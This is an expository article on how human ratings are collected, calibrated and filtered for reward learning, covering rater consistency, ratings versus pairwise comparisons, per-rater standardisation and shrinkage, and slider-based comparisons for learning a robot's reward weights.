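Real ratings bunch on a few neighbouring scores. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) used experts' ratings of students' practice counselling conversations on a five-level scale. Most scores were 3 or 4. Two experts scoring the same conversation gave exactly the same score in 42 to 47% of cases. If a one-point difference counted as agreement, any two scores of 3 or 4 would match, even if the experts couldn't tell good conversations from weaker ones.

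Counting matches is a crude way to test ratings that will be used to learn a reward function. Exact matching treats a change from 6 to 7 and a change from 2 to 9 as equal failures, although the first does much less damage. A two-point tolerance treats 5 and 7 as the same judgment, when the learner may need that difference. An alpha based on squared differences would suit the purpose better.

### Repeated ratings of AI outputs

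Several studies from 2026 had raters repeat a few items, and their ratings were fairly consistent over short periods. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating 16 out of 24 times for overall similarity and 19 out of 24 times for similarity of meaning. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts rated spoken descriptions, made for blind viewers, of what happens on screen. Self-agreement on overall quality reached a kappa of 0.72 in Italian and 0.80 in German, but each language had only one annotator. Self-agreement was much lower when the annotators had to name particular faults, with a kappa of 0.04 for missing context.

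Ratings were less consistent with a longer gap and a more personal question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They could call either answer "slightly better" or "much better", or call the two about the same. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in which they had preferred one answer. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better".

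That pattern suggests that the stated strength of a preference carries real information, which is encouraging for graded comparisons. But with so few repeats, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The measure also ignores whether people gave the same strength again. The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which removes many of the small differences that a model learning magnitudes should get right.

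People may not even recognise which preference is their own. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu secretly swapped the answers participants had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

Inconsistency is easier to see on finer scales. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset called PRISM for nearly identical chatbot exchanges that the same person had scored more than once from 0 to 100. Of 683 pairs of scores, 136 (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points. Scores drawn evenly at random would differ that much about 73% of the time, so the pairs were far more consistent than guesses. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their own pairs, well above the overall 20%, so the more consistent people must have contributed more of the pairs. One person gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock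 greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such a person has no real opinion and answers only because the form requires it. They chose this example because it was inconsistent, so it does not show how often people rate this way.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests, again from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of requests. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may partly come from the scale's upper limit, since someone who rates most requests near 100 has less room to vary. Still, if unreliable raters tend to err in one direction, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people will not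 cancel their errors.

### When ratings and rankings disagree

If ratings and comparisons measure the same judgment, the higher-rated answer should usually win a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Thirteen people rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, which disagreed with the direct comparisons on 59.4% of pairs.

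Most of these disagreements were mild. In about 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2%. But they agreed on just 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced each result, for a kappa of only 0.11.

The two formats also had different raters, so the change of format may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues separately measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and rankings is about 63%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the study combined three people's judgments in each format, which should have reduced the noise. But their similarity suggests that much of the 59.4% disagreement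 between formats reflects ordinary disagreement between people about answers of similar quality. All the answers came from the same model, and the pairs on which the formats disagreed were closer in rated quality than the others.

The format may still change what people pay attention to. For one pair of answers, the people comparing them preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the ranking-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the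 ranking-trained model's advantage disappeared.

The problem remains when the same people use both formats. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. They scored one translation at a time by marking its errors, scored two side by side in the same way, and simply said which of two was better. Scores from single translations agreed with the direct comparisons on 55% of pairs, and with the side-by-side scores on only 64%, even though the scoring method was the same. Seeing a second translation, or doing the work again later, changed over a third of the verdicts.

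People seem to agree more when they compare items than when they rate them, though the size of the difference varies. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the same experts rated and compared the same 150 paintings. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of comparisons but on 5.7% of ratings. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a comparison had three possible answers and a rating had five. After the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, unanimity rose to 28.7%, and alpha was 0.309 for ratings and 0.373 for direct comparisons. The conversion removes the effect of one expert marking lower than another. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, since an expert who sorts fifty paintings into five grades must give many of them the same score.

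Among Song and colleagues' translators, the advantage of direct comparisons over scores almost disappeared. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.22 for scores and 0.24 for direct comparisons in Chinese to English, and 0.23 and 0.24 in English to German. Agreement on individual passages was low, but when the researchers averaged the Chinese-to-English judgments over many passages, all three methods produced the same winner in each of five contests between translation systems.

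## Putting different raters on a common scale

Calibration tries to remove differences in how raters use a scale, such as a habit of marking low, before a reward model learns from their scores. It is clearly needed for the dataset released with *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where people rating simulated robots chose their own scales and could extend them partway through, but it is also needed when everyone uses the same form.

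### Standardising each rater's scores

The usual correction subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Standardizing each rater's scores gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however harsh or cautious the rater was. *QoNext* (2025) did this with 15,768 five-point ratings of chatbot answers.

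The formula doesn't distinguish a harsh rater from a rater who saw bad work. Suppose Ana and Ben would give any particular delivery the same score on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana watches an ordinary mix of deliveries, while Ben happens to see only poor ones.

| Rater | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.58 | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 |
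| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.29 | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 |

The raw scores were perfectly comparable. After the correction, Ben's 4 is equal to Ana's 8 and higher than her 6, while her own 4 becomes −0.39. The correction also doubles the gaps between Ben's scores relative to Ana's. A reward model fitted to these numbers would score Ben's best delivery as excellent, even though it was poor.

Something similar has happened in WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. Judges score translations from 0 to 100, and the organisers rank the systems by their average standardised scores. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, notes that a score of 50 standardises to 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, but to 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75. When judges scored isolated sentences, nearly every batch included translations from every system. From 2019, many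 judges read sentences within whole documents instead, and batches were often too small to include every system.

Knowles recalculated the rankings without the judgments of the human translations included for comparison. If standardising corrected only for differences between judges, removing these judgments should not have changed the order of the remaining systems. The order changed in 4 of 21 rankings based on isolated sentences and in 18 of 25 based on documents. Many of these changes only swapped nearly tied systems, but in 12 of the document rankings and 1 of the sentence rankings, the groups of systems that differed significantly from each other also changed.

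Standardising therefore works best when each rater sees a large random sample from the same pool of items. Even then, it can only shift and rescale a rater's scores.

### Using a reward model to judge the material

Another approach estimates how good the material was and judges each rater's harshness against that. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, compares people's scores with a reward model's predictions for the same answers:

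score = slope × predicted reward + offset

The offset measures how lenient a rater is, and the slope measures how much their score rises when the predicted reward rises by one. Ben would not look harsh under this method if the reward model also predicted low rewards for the deliveries he saw, but he would if the model overrated them.

A rater with only a few scores gives an unreliable slope and offset, so Raj moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

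weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much raters really differ, and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the rater's own estimate gets a quarter of the weight and the average gets the rest. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot exchanges scored from 0 to 100. With one slope and offset for everyone, the typical error in predicting a person's other scores was 25.5 points. Estimating each person's slope and offset separately reduced the error to 23.7 points, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.58% lower than with the common formula. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%, so most of the benefit came from correcting for leniency. The reward model picked the preferred answer in only 64% of new people's comparisons,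 which may have made differences in slope hard to detect.

The method needed at least five ratings per person. With about three, it did worse than the common formula. Separate estimates without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the common formula. The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Shrinkage moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average, and Raj warns that this could flatten the scores of under-represented groups if their members tend to give fewer ratings. Correcting by demographic group would not replace individual calibration, because only gender, out of six characteristics, had a detectable relation to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

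For any one rater, a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so the correction changes only the sizes of the predicted scores. A benchmark that checks only which answer comes first would show no improvement.

### Separate cut-points for each rater

Shifting and stretching raters' scores can't remove all the differences between them. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied WMT judges who all scored the same set of about 100 sentences on a slider. One English-to-Japanese judge put 98 of 100 scores near 33, 67 or 100, where the slider had tick marks, while other judges spread their scores much more evenly. The rating form had a similar effect in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which reports spikes at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, its starting position.

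In a model with cut-points, each behaviour has a position on a hidden scale of quality, and each rater divides that scale at their own boundaries, so a rating corresponds to a range of positions. One person may give a 5 to anything above 70 on the hidden scale, while another gives it only above 90. The model estimates the boundaries and positions together, allowing for some random error in each judgment. A 5 from the stricter person then counts as stronger evidence of quality.

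This flexibility requires more data. A five-point scale has four boundaries per rater, and a person who rarely gives a 1 provides little evidence about their lowest boundary. Raters must also be linked by items they have both rated, or by a chain of such items through other raters. Otherwise, Ben's low scores could again mean either strict boundaries or poor deliveries. The distances between boundaries also depend on the assumed distribution of the random error. Bond and Lang's objection to happiness scales applies here too, since a different assumption could stretch parts of the hidden scale without changing anyone's grades.

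*ReasonEdit* (2026) uses a simpler conversion for ratings of written critiques of edited images. It replaces each grade with its percentile among that annotator's own grades, averages the percentiles across annotators, and converts the average to a position on a bell curve. If an annotator gives a 5 to the top 20% of critiques, those critiques span the 80th to 100th percentiles, so each gets the midpoint, 90, which corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If another annotator gives a 5 to only the top 10%, each of those critiques gets 95, which corresponds to 1.64 standard deviations.

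The conversion preserves each annotator's ordering and handles unevenly used grades well. But the bell curve now sets the sizes of the gaps between scores, regardless of how large the annotators thought they were. The conversion would also treat Ana and Ben exactly as standardising did, because each gave four different scores and the percentiles depend only on the order of those scores.

### Shared reference items

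The most direct way to distinguish harsh raters from poor material is to have everyone score some of the same items. If Ana and Ben rate the same ten deliveries, any difference between their averages must come from the raters. The researcher can then standardise each person's other scores using their mean and standard deviation on those ten. Knowles proposed this for WMT in 2021, and the organisers collected scores on a shared set for six language pairs in 2022.

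Knowles and Lo found that judges tended to use the slider in much the same way on the shared sentences as in their later work. They also found that standardising each batch separately can give different scores to two translations that a judge scored the same on different days, because the batches had different averages. In the worst case, the rank correlation between a judge's raw and standardised scores was only 0.76, so standardising had changed the order in which the judge ranked the translations. Using one mean and standard deviation for all of a judge's work avoids this.

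The shared items have to cover the range of quality that raters will see. Rating them also takes time. For English to Japanese, 17 judges completed the shared batch, but the median judge did only four more batches, so a substantial part of the work went into calibration.

One judge in that group scored every shared sentence between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of those scores is about 0.8, so standardising would turn a difference of one point into 1.3 standard deviations. One point may be only six pixels on the screen, so dividing by a very small spread magnifies tiny mouse movements along with any real judgment.

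Shared items also show disagreement that calibration can't fix. If two people rank the same sentences differently, no choice of slope, offset or cut-points will make their scores match. Among the English-to-Japanese judges, the median rank correlation between two people's scores was 0.25, and for one pair it was −0.10.

Survey researchers use vignettes for a similar purpose. Everyone rates the health of the same invented person, and the researcher uses those ratings to adjust what people report about their own health. This assumes that everyone pictures the invented person in the same way and applies the same standard to themselves. Using a reference clip of a robot requires a similar assumption. If the clip shows the robot passing close to a hot stove and one rater is more alarmed by this than the others, aligning everyone's scores for the clip will remove a real difference of opinion.

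### Dropping inconsistent raters

Rescaling scores seems pointless when raters contradict themselves too often. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested standardising and filtering together, then used the ratings to train a translation system. They took 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks, two for each sentence, one from a general system and one from a system adapted to the talks. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw both translations of each sentence together and chose the better one or stated no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice to measure how often raters agreed with themselves.

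The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, raw | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Agreement after standardising | 0.282 | – |
| Agreement after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.506 (8 of 16 kept) | 0.391 (5 of 14 kept) |
| Agreement after dropping disputed translations instead | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Average self-agreement | 0.401 | 0.509 |

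The difference in self-agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), so choices between pairs had no clear advantage. Ratings came out ahead only after filtering by rater, and that comparison was between 8 people and 5, with a different cutoff for each format. When the researchers instead removed the translations that people disagreed about most, pairs came out slightly ahead. Both filtered figures for ratings also include standardising, which has no counterpart for choices between pairs.

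Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two reward models, one by minimising squared error against the standardised, averaged ratings and the other by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the choices. Because they had so little human data, they also trained both models on about 90,000 translations scored by a program. They compared the predicted rewards for 1,314 new translations with the number of edits each needed to reach a human translation. A good reward model should give lower rewards to translations that need more edits. Both rank correlations were weak, at −0.219 for the model trained on ratings and −0.131 for the one trained on pairs. Filtering out inconsistent raters changed them to −0.234 and −0.126.

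Finally, they used the reward models to train a translation system and measured the results by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The system started at 27.0. It reached 28.1 with the ratings model and 27.8 with the pairs model. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, gave 27.5. Using the filtered ratings also gave 28.1.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that more reliable feedback leads to better reward models and better translations, but their results only partly support this. The raw ratings and pairwise choices were almost equally reliable, and filtering raised agreement among raters from 0.282 to 0.506 without improving the translations. Filtering also discarded half the raters, and having fewer judgments per translation may have offset the benefit of more consistent raters. Ratings may have worked better than pairwise choices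 because a rating contains more information, or because of how each model learned.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), a later review, cites the study as evidence against the assumption that pairs are easier to judge. It quotes only the filtered figures, 0.51 and 0.39. But the students had rated pairs slightly easier, at 5.69 for ease on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.8 for single translations.

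The study dates from a time when reward models were small networks trained almost from scratch. Later studies have not shown that standardised ratings generally produce more agreement than comparisons. Song and colleagues' professional translators agreed about equally with both methods in 2025, while the experts who judged paintings in a 2026 study agreed somewhat more when comparing. The finding that standardising helps has held up better, at least where raters see similar material. All the raters in the 2018 study judged the same translations, so the problem that Knowles later found with standardising at WMT did not arise.

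Anyone who drops raters for inconsistency has to choose a cutoff. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring how much attentive people vary on items with an obvious answer, and placing the cutoff 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above their average difference. Where that isn't possible, they suggest treating differences of up to 15 points on a 100-point scale as consistent and those above 30 as inconsistent. A third option is to set the cutoff at the smallest difference that would change what the machine learns. This fits reward learning best, because a ten-point inconsistency matters little when comparing a terrible answer with a good one but may reverse the order of two similar answers.

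*QoNext* removes raters whose scores correlate below 0.5 with the group average. This catches careless raters, but it also removes anyone with consistent but unusual preferences, and it makes the remaining raters look more unanimous than the population they came from. Knowles and Lo give an example of how careful raters can disagree, in which a translation is ideal in one dialect and wrong in another.

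### Adjusting for drift, and the STEADY filter

Using a single mean and standard deviation for each rater also assumes that the rater doesn't change. When Yu and colleagues showed people the same clips twice, most people's average rating changed between viewings. Over longer use, this drift may be modest compared with the differences between people. When Raj fitted each person's slope and offset to their earlier PRISM scores and used them to predict the later ones, the improvement was 7.55%, close to the 8.58% from a random split.

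The obvious remedy, comparing each score with the rater's recent average, would hide any improvement in the machine, because the average should rise as the machine improves. This is the same problem as Ben's, but over time. Repeating a few reference items at intervals would help, because a change in their scores can't come from a change in the machine, though it could still reflect what the rater has seen in between.

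Yu and colleagues designed STEADY to handle scores that arrive one at a time from a single person. It assumes that a rater has one range of scores for behaviour they like and another for behaviour they dislike, and that both ranges can change. It works as follows:

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, putting those above it in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever leaves the two groups further apart. The distance between the groups is the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.
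3. It gives the score a weight that depends on its position. The weight is above 1 if the score lies beyond its own group's average, on the side away from the other group, and usually below 1 if it lies between the two averages.
4. If the score falls within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, it reduces the overlap by moving the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group. It makes an exception when the new score is itself the extreme one.
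5. It passes the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by the weight to the learning algorithm as the reward.

If a new score is beyond its group's average, its weight is 1, plus the share of the group's scores that fall between the two groups' averages, plus the share that fall between the group's own average and the new score. If those shares are 45% and 20%, the weight is 1.65. The weight therefore depends on how often the person gives each score, so a step from 7 to 8 can change it more than a step from 8 to 9.

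To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's recorded feedback and ran each model ten times on the real robot arm. They measured performance with the task's own reward, which the models never received during training, on a scale from −50 to 14. STEADY's models averaged 4.22 more return than models trained on good/bad clicks and 5.12 more than models trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted to allow negative values. They averaged 4.99 more than models trained with every score above 5 labeled good and the rest bad. Models trained by comparing each score with the average of the last 20 did worst, averaging 6.07 less than STEADY's, even though the researchers had tried many window lengths.

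This is good evidence that processing scores carefully can make them more useful than good/bad clicks, at least on an easy task with 45 people in each group. It is weaker evidence about how to put raters on a common scale, because each model learned from only one person. STEADY's first step would also mislabel Ben's scores. If his first 20 deliveries were all poor, it would still put the ones he scored above his average in the positive group and reward the robot for them.

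### Whose intensity counts

Giving every rater the same spread can change which option wins, as well as how noisy the ratings are. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route that leaves a kerb ramp clear or a fast route that blocks it. A wheelchair user scores the slow route 9 and the fast one 1. Two other customers each score the slow route 5 and the fast one 7. The raw totals are 19 for the slow route and 15 for the fast one. If we standardise each person's two scores, everyone's preference becomes equally strong, and the fast route wins because two of the three people prefer it.

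The correction would be right if the wheelchair user simply liked extreme numbers, but not if they cared more about the choice of route. Only the spread of each person's scores matters here, because everyone has scored both routes and so adding or subtracting a constant for each person would not affect the choice.

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, where utility is a numerical representation of a person's preferences. Tripling all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices, and the same is true of a robot's rewards. According to *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons*, choices alone cannot settle how one person's strength of preference compares with another's. Narens and Luce (1983) cite the economist Jevons, who could see no way to compare the amount of feeling in two minds. Yet people make such comparisons all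 the time, for example when they give up a seat to someone who needs it more.

One proposed solution is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1, treat people just as symmetrically. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, and that it is unfair. He concluded that well-being can't consist in satisfying preferences, since a theory of well-being must allow fair comparisons. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that his standard for theories of well-being would also undermine other plausible theories.

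*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively defends dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation, so that everyone has the same variance, mainly because this best gives everyone an "equal say". The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana likes one of ten chatbot answers and finds the other nine equally bad, while Ben likes five and finds five equally bad. If the choice is between an answer only Ana likes and one only Ben likes, the zero-one rule treats Ana's loss from not getting hers as equal to Ben's from not getting his. With equal variance, Ana's loss counts as 3.2 and Ben's as 1.9, because Ana's preferences are concentrated on a single answer.

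The paper also favours equalising people across all the options they might face, because equalising them separately for each decision can produce circular preferences. With only two options, equalising amounts to a majority vote, as in the kerb-ramp example. If three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, they would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two to one. For raters, the nearest equivalent to using all the options is to calculate each person's spread from a broad shared set of items, as Knowles and Lo recommend for a different reason.

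Rescaling raters' scores to have equal spread is easiest to justify when they are all estimating the same thing, such as the accuracy of a translation. A wide spread is then weak evidence of how much accuracy matters to the rater. When people rate how a machine's behaviour affects them, a wide spread may be the only sign that they have more at stake. Raw scores preserve that sign, but they also give extra weight to anyone who habitually uses the ends of the scale. Asking raters to answer in sums of money provides a shared unit, though a dollar usually matters more to a poor rater than to a rich one.

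## Learning from a slider between two options

Calibration usually adjusts people's scores before a reward model learns from them, but a learner can also estimate a person's habits and preferences together. Wilde and colleagues do this for graded comparisons, in which a customer watches two robot trajectories and moves a slider towards the better one. Their method depends on a user model, a formula for how a person turns a difference in reward into a slider position.

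### From a reward difference to a slider position

The slider runs from −1 to 1, but a trajectory's reward, the weighted sum of its features, is not limited to that range. The user model therefore uses the largest reward gap as a reference size. This gap is the difference in reward between the best and worst trajectories the robot could take, judged by this customer's weights.

A customer might save the end of the slider for a difference that large, but many people would get there sooner. The saturation parameter α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the largest gap at which the slider reaches its end. For two trajectories P and Q, a customer who makes no errors gives the answer

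slider position = (reward of P − reward of Q) / (α × largest gap)

and stops at 1 or −1 if the formula goes beyond those values. With α at 0.25, a quarter of the largest gap already earns the strongest answer. The robot doesn't know α or the largest gap in advance.

Suppose the robot has three options. A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0, 0). The customer's true weights are 3 and 1, so the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, and the largest gap is 3. If α is 1, the customer's answer for A over B is (3 − 1) / 3 = 2/3. A robot that knows α is 1, and that neither weight is negative, can work backwards. The largest gap is w₁, the reward of A, so w₁ − w₂ must be two thirds of w₁, which makes the first weight exactly three times the second. (Without the rule against negative weights, −1 and −3 would fit too. A question about B and C would exclude them.)

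Plain choices provide much less information. The customer prefers A to B and B to C, but any positive weights would produce those preferences as long as the first is larger than the second. The ratio of the first weight to the second could be 1.01 to 1 or 100 to 1.

Now suppose the customer saturates at half the largest gap, and the robot doesn't know this. The slider reaches its end at a difference of 1.5. A leads B by 2, so the answer is 1. B leads C by 1, so the answer is 1 / 1.5 = 2/3. Call the unknown difference at which the slider reaches its end s. The robot can then reason as follows:

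1. The answer for B over C means that w₂ = 2s/3.
2. The answer for A over B means that w₁ − w₂ is at least s, so w₁ is at least 5s/3.
3. The ratio of the weights is therefore at least 2.5.
4. The largest gap is w₁, so α, which is s / w₁, is at most 0.6.

The true values, a ratio of 3 and an α of 0.5, satisfy these conditions, but so do a ratio of 6 with an α of 0.25 and a ratio of 15 with an α of 0.1. Asking about A and C would not distinguish these pairs, because the answer is 1 in every case. A robot that wrongly assumed an α of 1 would find no weights that fit both answers.

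Suppose the customer also compares B with another option, D, which has the features (0.5, 0) and so a reward of 1.5. D's lead over B is 0.5, and the customer answers 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3. This is half the answer for B over C, so D's lead over B must be half of B's lead over C, whatever s is, which gives a ratio of exactly 3. Answers short of the ends of the slider therefore provide cardinal information even when α is unknown, but an answer at the end gives only a minimum.

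These answers don't show the absolute size of a customer's weights. A customer with weights of 30 and 10 would put the slider in the same places as one with weights of 3 and 1, because the slider shows each gap as a fraction of the largest one. These fractions are enough to serve one customer, but not to decide whose wishes matter more when two customers disagree, or how much electricity a better delivery is worth.

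The fractions also depend on what else the robot could do. If it could drop the drink, at a reward of −6, the largest gap would grow from 3 to 9. With α at 1, the answer for A over B would fall from 2/3 to 2/9, although neither option had changed. The model assumes that the customer has the same range in mind for every question. But people's ratings shift with what they have seen, so a customer may well move the slider less after watching a very bad delivery, and a single fixed α can't represent that change.

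### Why exact answers cannot do worse than choices

Wilde and colleagues prove that, if customers make no errors, the slider does at least as well in the worst case as choices between the same pairs. When a customer chooses P over Q, the robot rules out all weights that give Q the higher reward. When the customer instead gives a slider answer between 0 and 1, the robot keeps only the weights for which P's reward minus Q's equals a particular number that is zero or more. For an answer of 1, the difference must be at least some positive number. In both cases, the slider rules out all the weights that the choice would have ruled out.

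Each slider answer therefore leaves the robot with a subset of the weights that a choice between the same two options would have left. The same holds after any number of questions, because the robot keeps only the weights that are consistent with every answer. The largest possible error within a set can't grow when weights are removed from it, which completes the proof.

The paper measures this error partly by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. Alignment is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, after questions comparing A with B and B with C, the lowest possible alignment is 0.89 with choices, about 0.95 with a slider whose α is 0.5 but unknown, and 1 with a slider whose α is known to be 1.

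The proof also assumes that the formula for slider positions is correct. Suppose a customer's positions instead follow the square root of the fraction. With α at 1, they would answer 0.82 for A over B instead of 0.67. The robot would infer a ratio of about 5.4 to 1 and rule out the true one. Choices would still be correct, because the distortion keeps the options in the same order.

### Allowing for errors

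Real customers may care about things the features leave out, or may be unsure. The full model adds a random error to the exact position, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and then rounds to the nearest mark on the slider. A step of 0.1 gives 21 marks, while a step of 1 leaves only −1, 0 and 1. Wilde and colleagues use the three-mark version to represent a choice with an "about equal" button.

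For their studies with people, they set σ to 0.35. A customer whose exact position is 2/3 would choose the nearest mark, 0.7, only 11% of the time. The customer would choose the end mark 21% of the time, because any error that would carry the slider past the end leaves it there instead, and would choose a mark on the wrong side of the middle 2% of the time.

The model adds the error after the slider has saturated. Once the exact position reaches 1, the error moves the slider back from the end 44% of the time, however much better one option is. The model therefore can't describe someone who reliably goes to the end for every strong preference. Adding the error to the reward difference first, then limiting the sum to the slider's range, would avoid this.

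The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible combination of weights and α. After each answer, it multiplies each combination's probability by the chance that a customer with those weights and that α would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After the last answer, its estimate is the average of the weights under these probabilities.

The table applies this rule to A and B, with three candidate ratios that start out equally likely and α known to be 1. It compares the robot's beliefs after a choice of A (with σ at 0.35) and after a slider answer of 0.7.

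| Ratio of the weights | Exact position | After choosing A | After 0.7, with σ at 0.35 | After 0.7, with σ at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.67 | 42% | 50% | 83% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.89 | 53% | 43% | 17% |

The choice favours the most lopsided weights, because a customer with a stronger preference is more likely to choose A. The slider answer favours 3 to 1, but only slightly if the customer's answers are as noisy as those in the studies. The robot would need several answers from such a customer to distinguish 3 to 1 from 9 to 1.

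### Choosing the next question

The robot learns nothing from asking the customer a question if every candidate predicts the same answer. All three candidates in the table, for example, predict an answer of 1 for A over C. Wilde and colleagues adapted two existing methods for picking more informative pairs.

With information gain, the robot asks about the pair it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. It samples candidate reward functions from its current beliefs. For each possible pair, it works out how likely every slider position is under each candidate, and how much it would learn on average. A good question is one where the candidates make fairly definite predictions that disagree. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that this method made learning from comparisons about ten times more data-efficient than the methods it replaced.

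Maximum regret looks for a misunderstanding that would lose the customer a lot of reward. Regret is the reward the customer loses if the robot acts on the wrong belief about what they want. Suppose the robot still thinks the customer may want either milk brought quickly over the stove or water brought slowly around it. The method adds the regret of mistaking the first preference for the second to the regret of the opposite mistake, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two preferences. It does this for each pair of candidate preferences and shows the best trajectory for each preference in the pair with the highest result.

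This takes less computation, because the robot doesn't have to consider every answer the customer could give. But the robot only shows trajectories that would be ideal for somebody, so it learns little about how the customer compares mediocre ones.

### Simulated drivers

The main simulation modeled a car sharing a road with another car. Ten features described each trajectory, including speed, smoothness, distance from the other car and the final lane. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 sets of weights at random and paired each with four values of α, from 0.25 to 1, for a total of 284 simulated users. Each user answered 20 questions about pairs from a set of 200 trajectories, with σ set to 0.1.

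Besides alignment, they measured relative reward, which is the customer's reward for the trajectory the robot chooses divided by the customer's reward for the best available trajectory.

| How the robot chose questions | Alignment, choices | Alignment, slider | Relative reward, choices | Relative reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
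| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The slider's advantage was statistically significant in every row (p < 0.001). These figures come from the body of the paper, and an appendix gives slightly different ones, including alignments with information gain of 0.79 for choices and 0.90 for the slider. In the appendix, the robot using information gain reached an alignment of 0.81 after ten slider answers, about the same as after 20 choices.

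The simulated customers followed the user model exactly, and the robot knew how noisy they were, so the results measure how much a slider helps if the model is right. The slider also improved alignment and relative reward when σ was 0.3. It improved both by a smaller margin in a simpler version of the task with four features.

The improvement in alignment looks larger than the improvement in behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe a robot that trades path length against jerkiness for a user who weights them equally. One estimate of the user's weights is 0.4 and 0.6, another is 0.6 and 0.4, and both have an alignment of 0.98. One led to a path with 98% of the best possible reward and the other to a path with 92%. When the destination changed, the estimate that had done worse produced the ideal path and the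 other did not.

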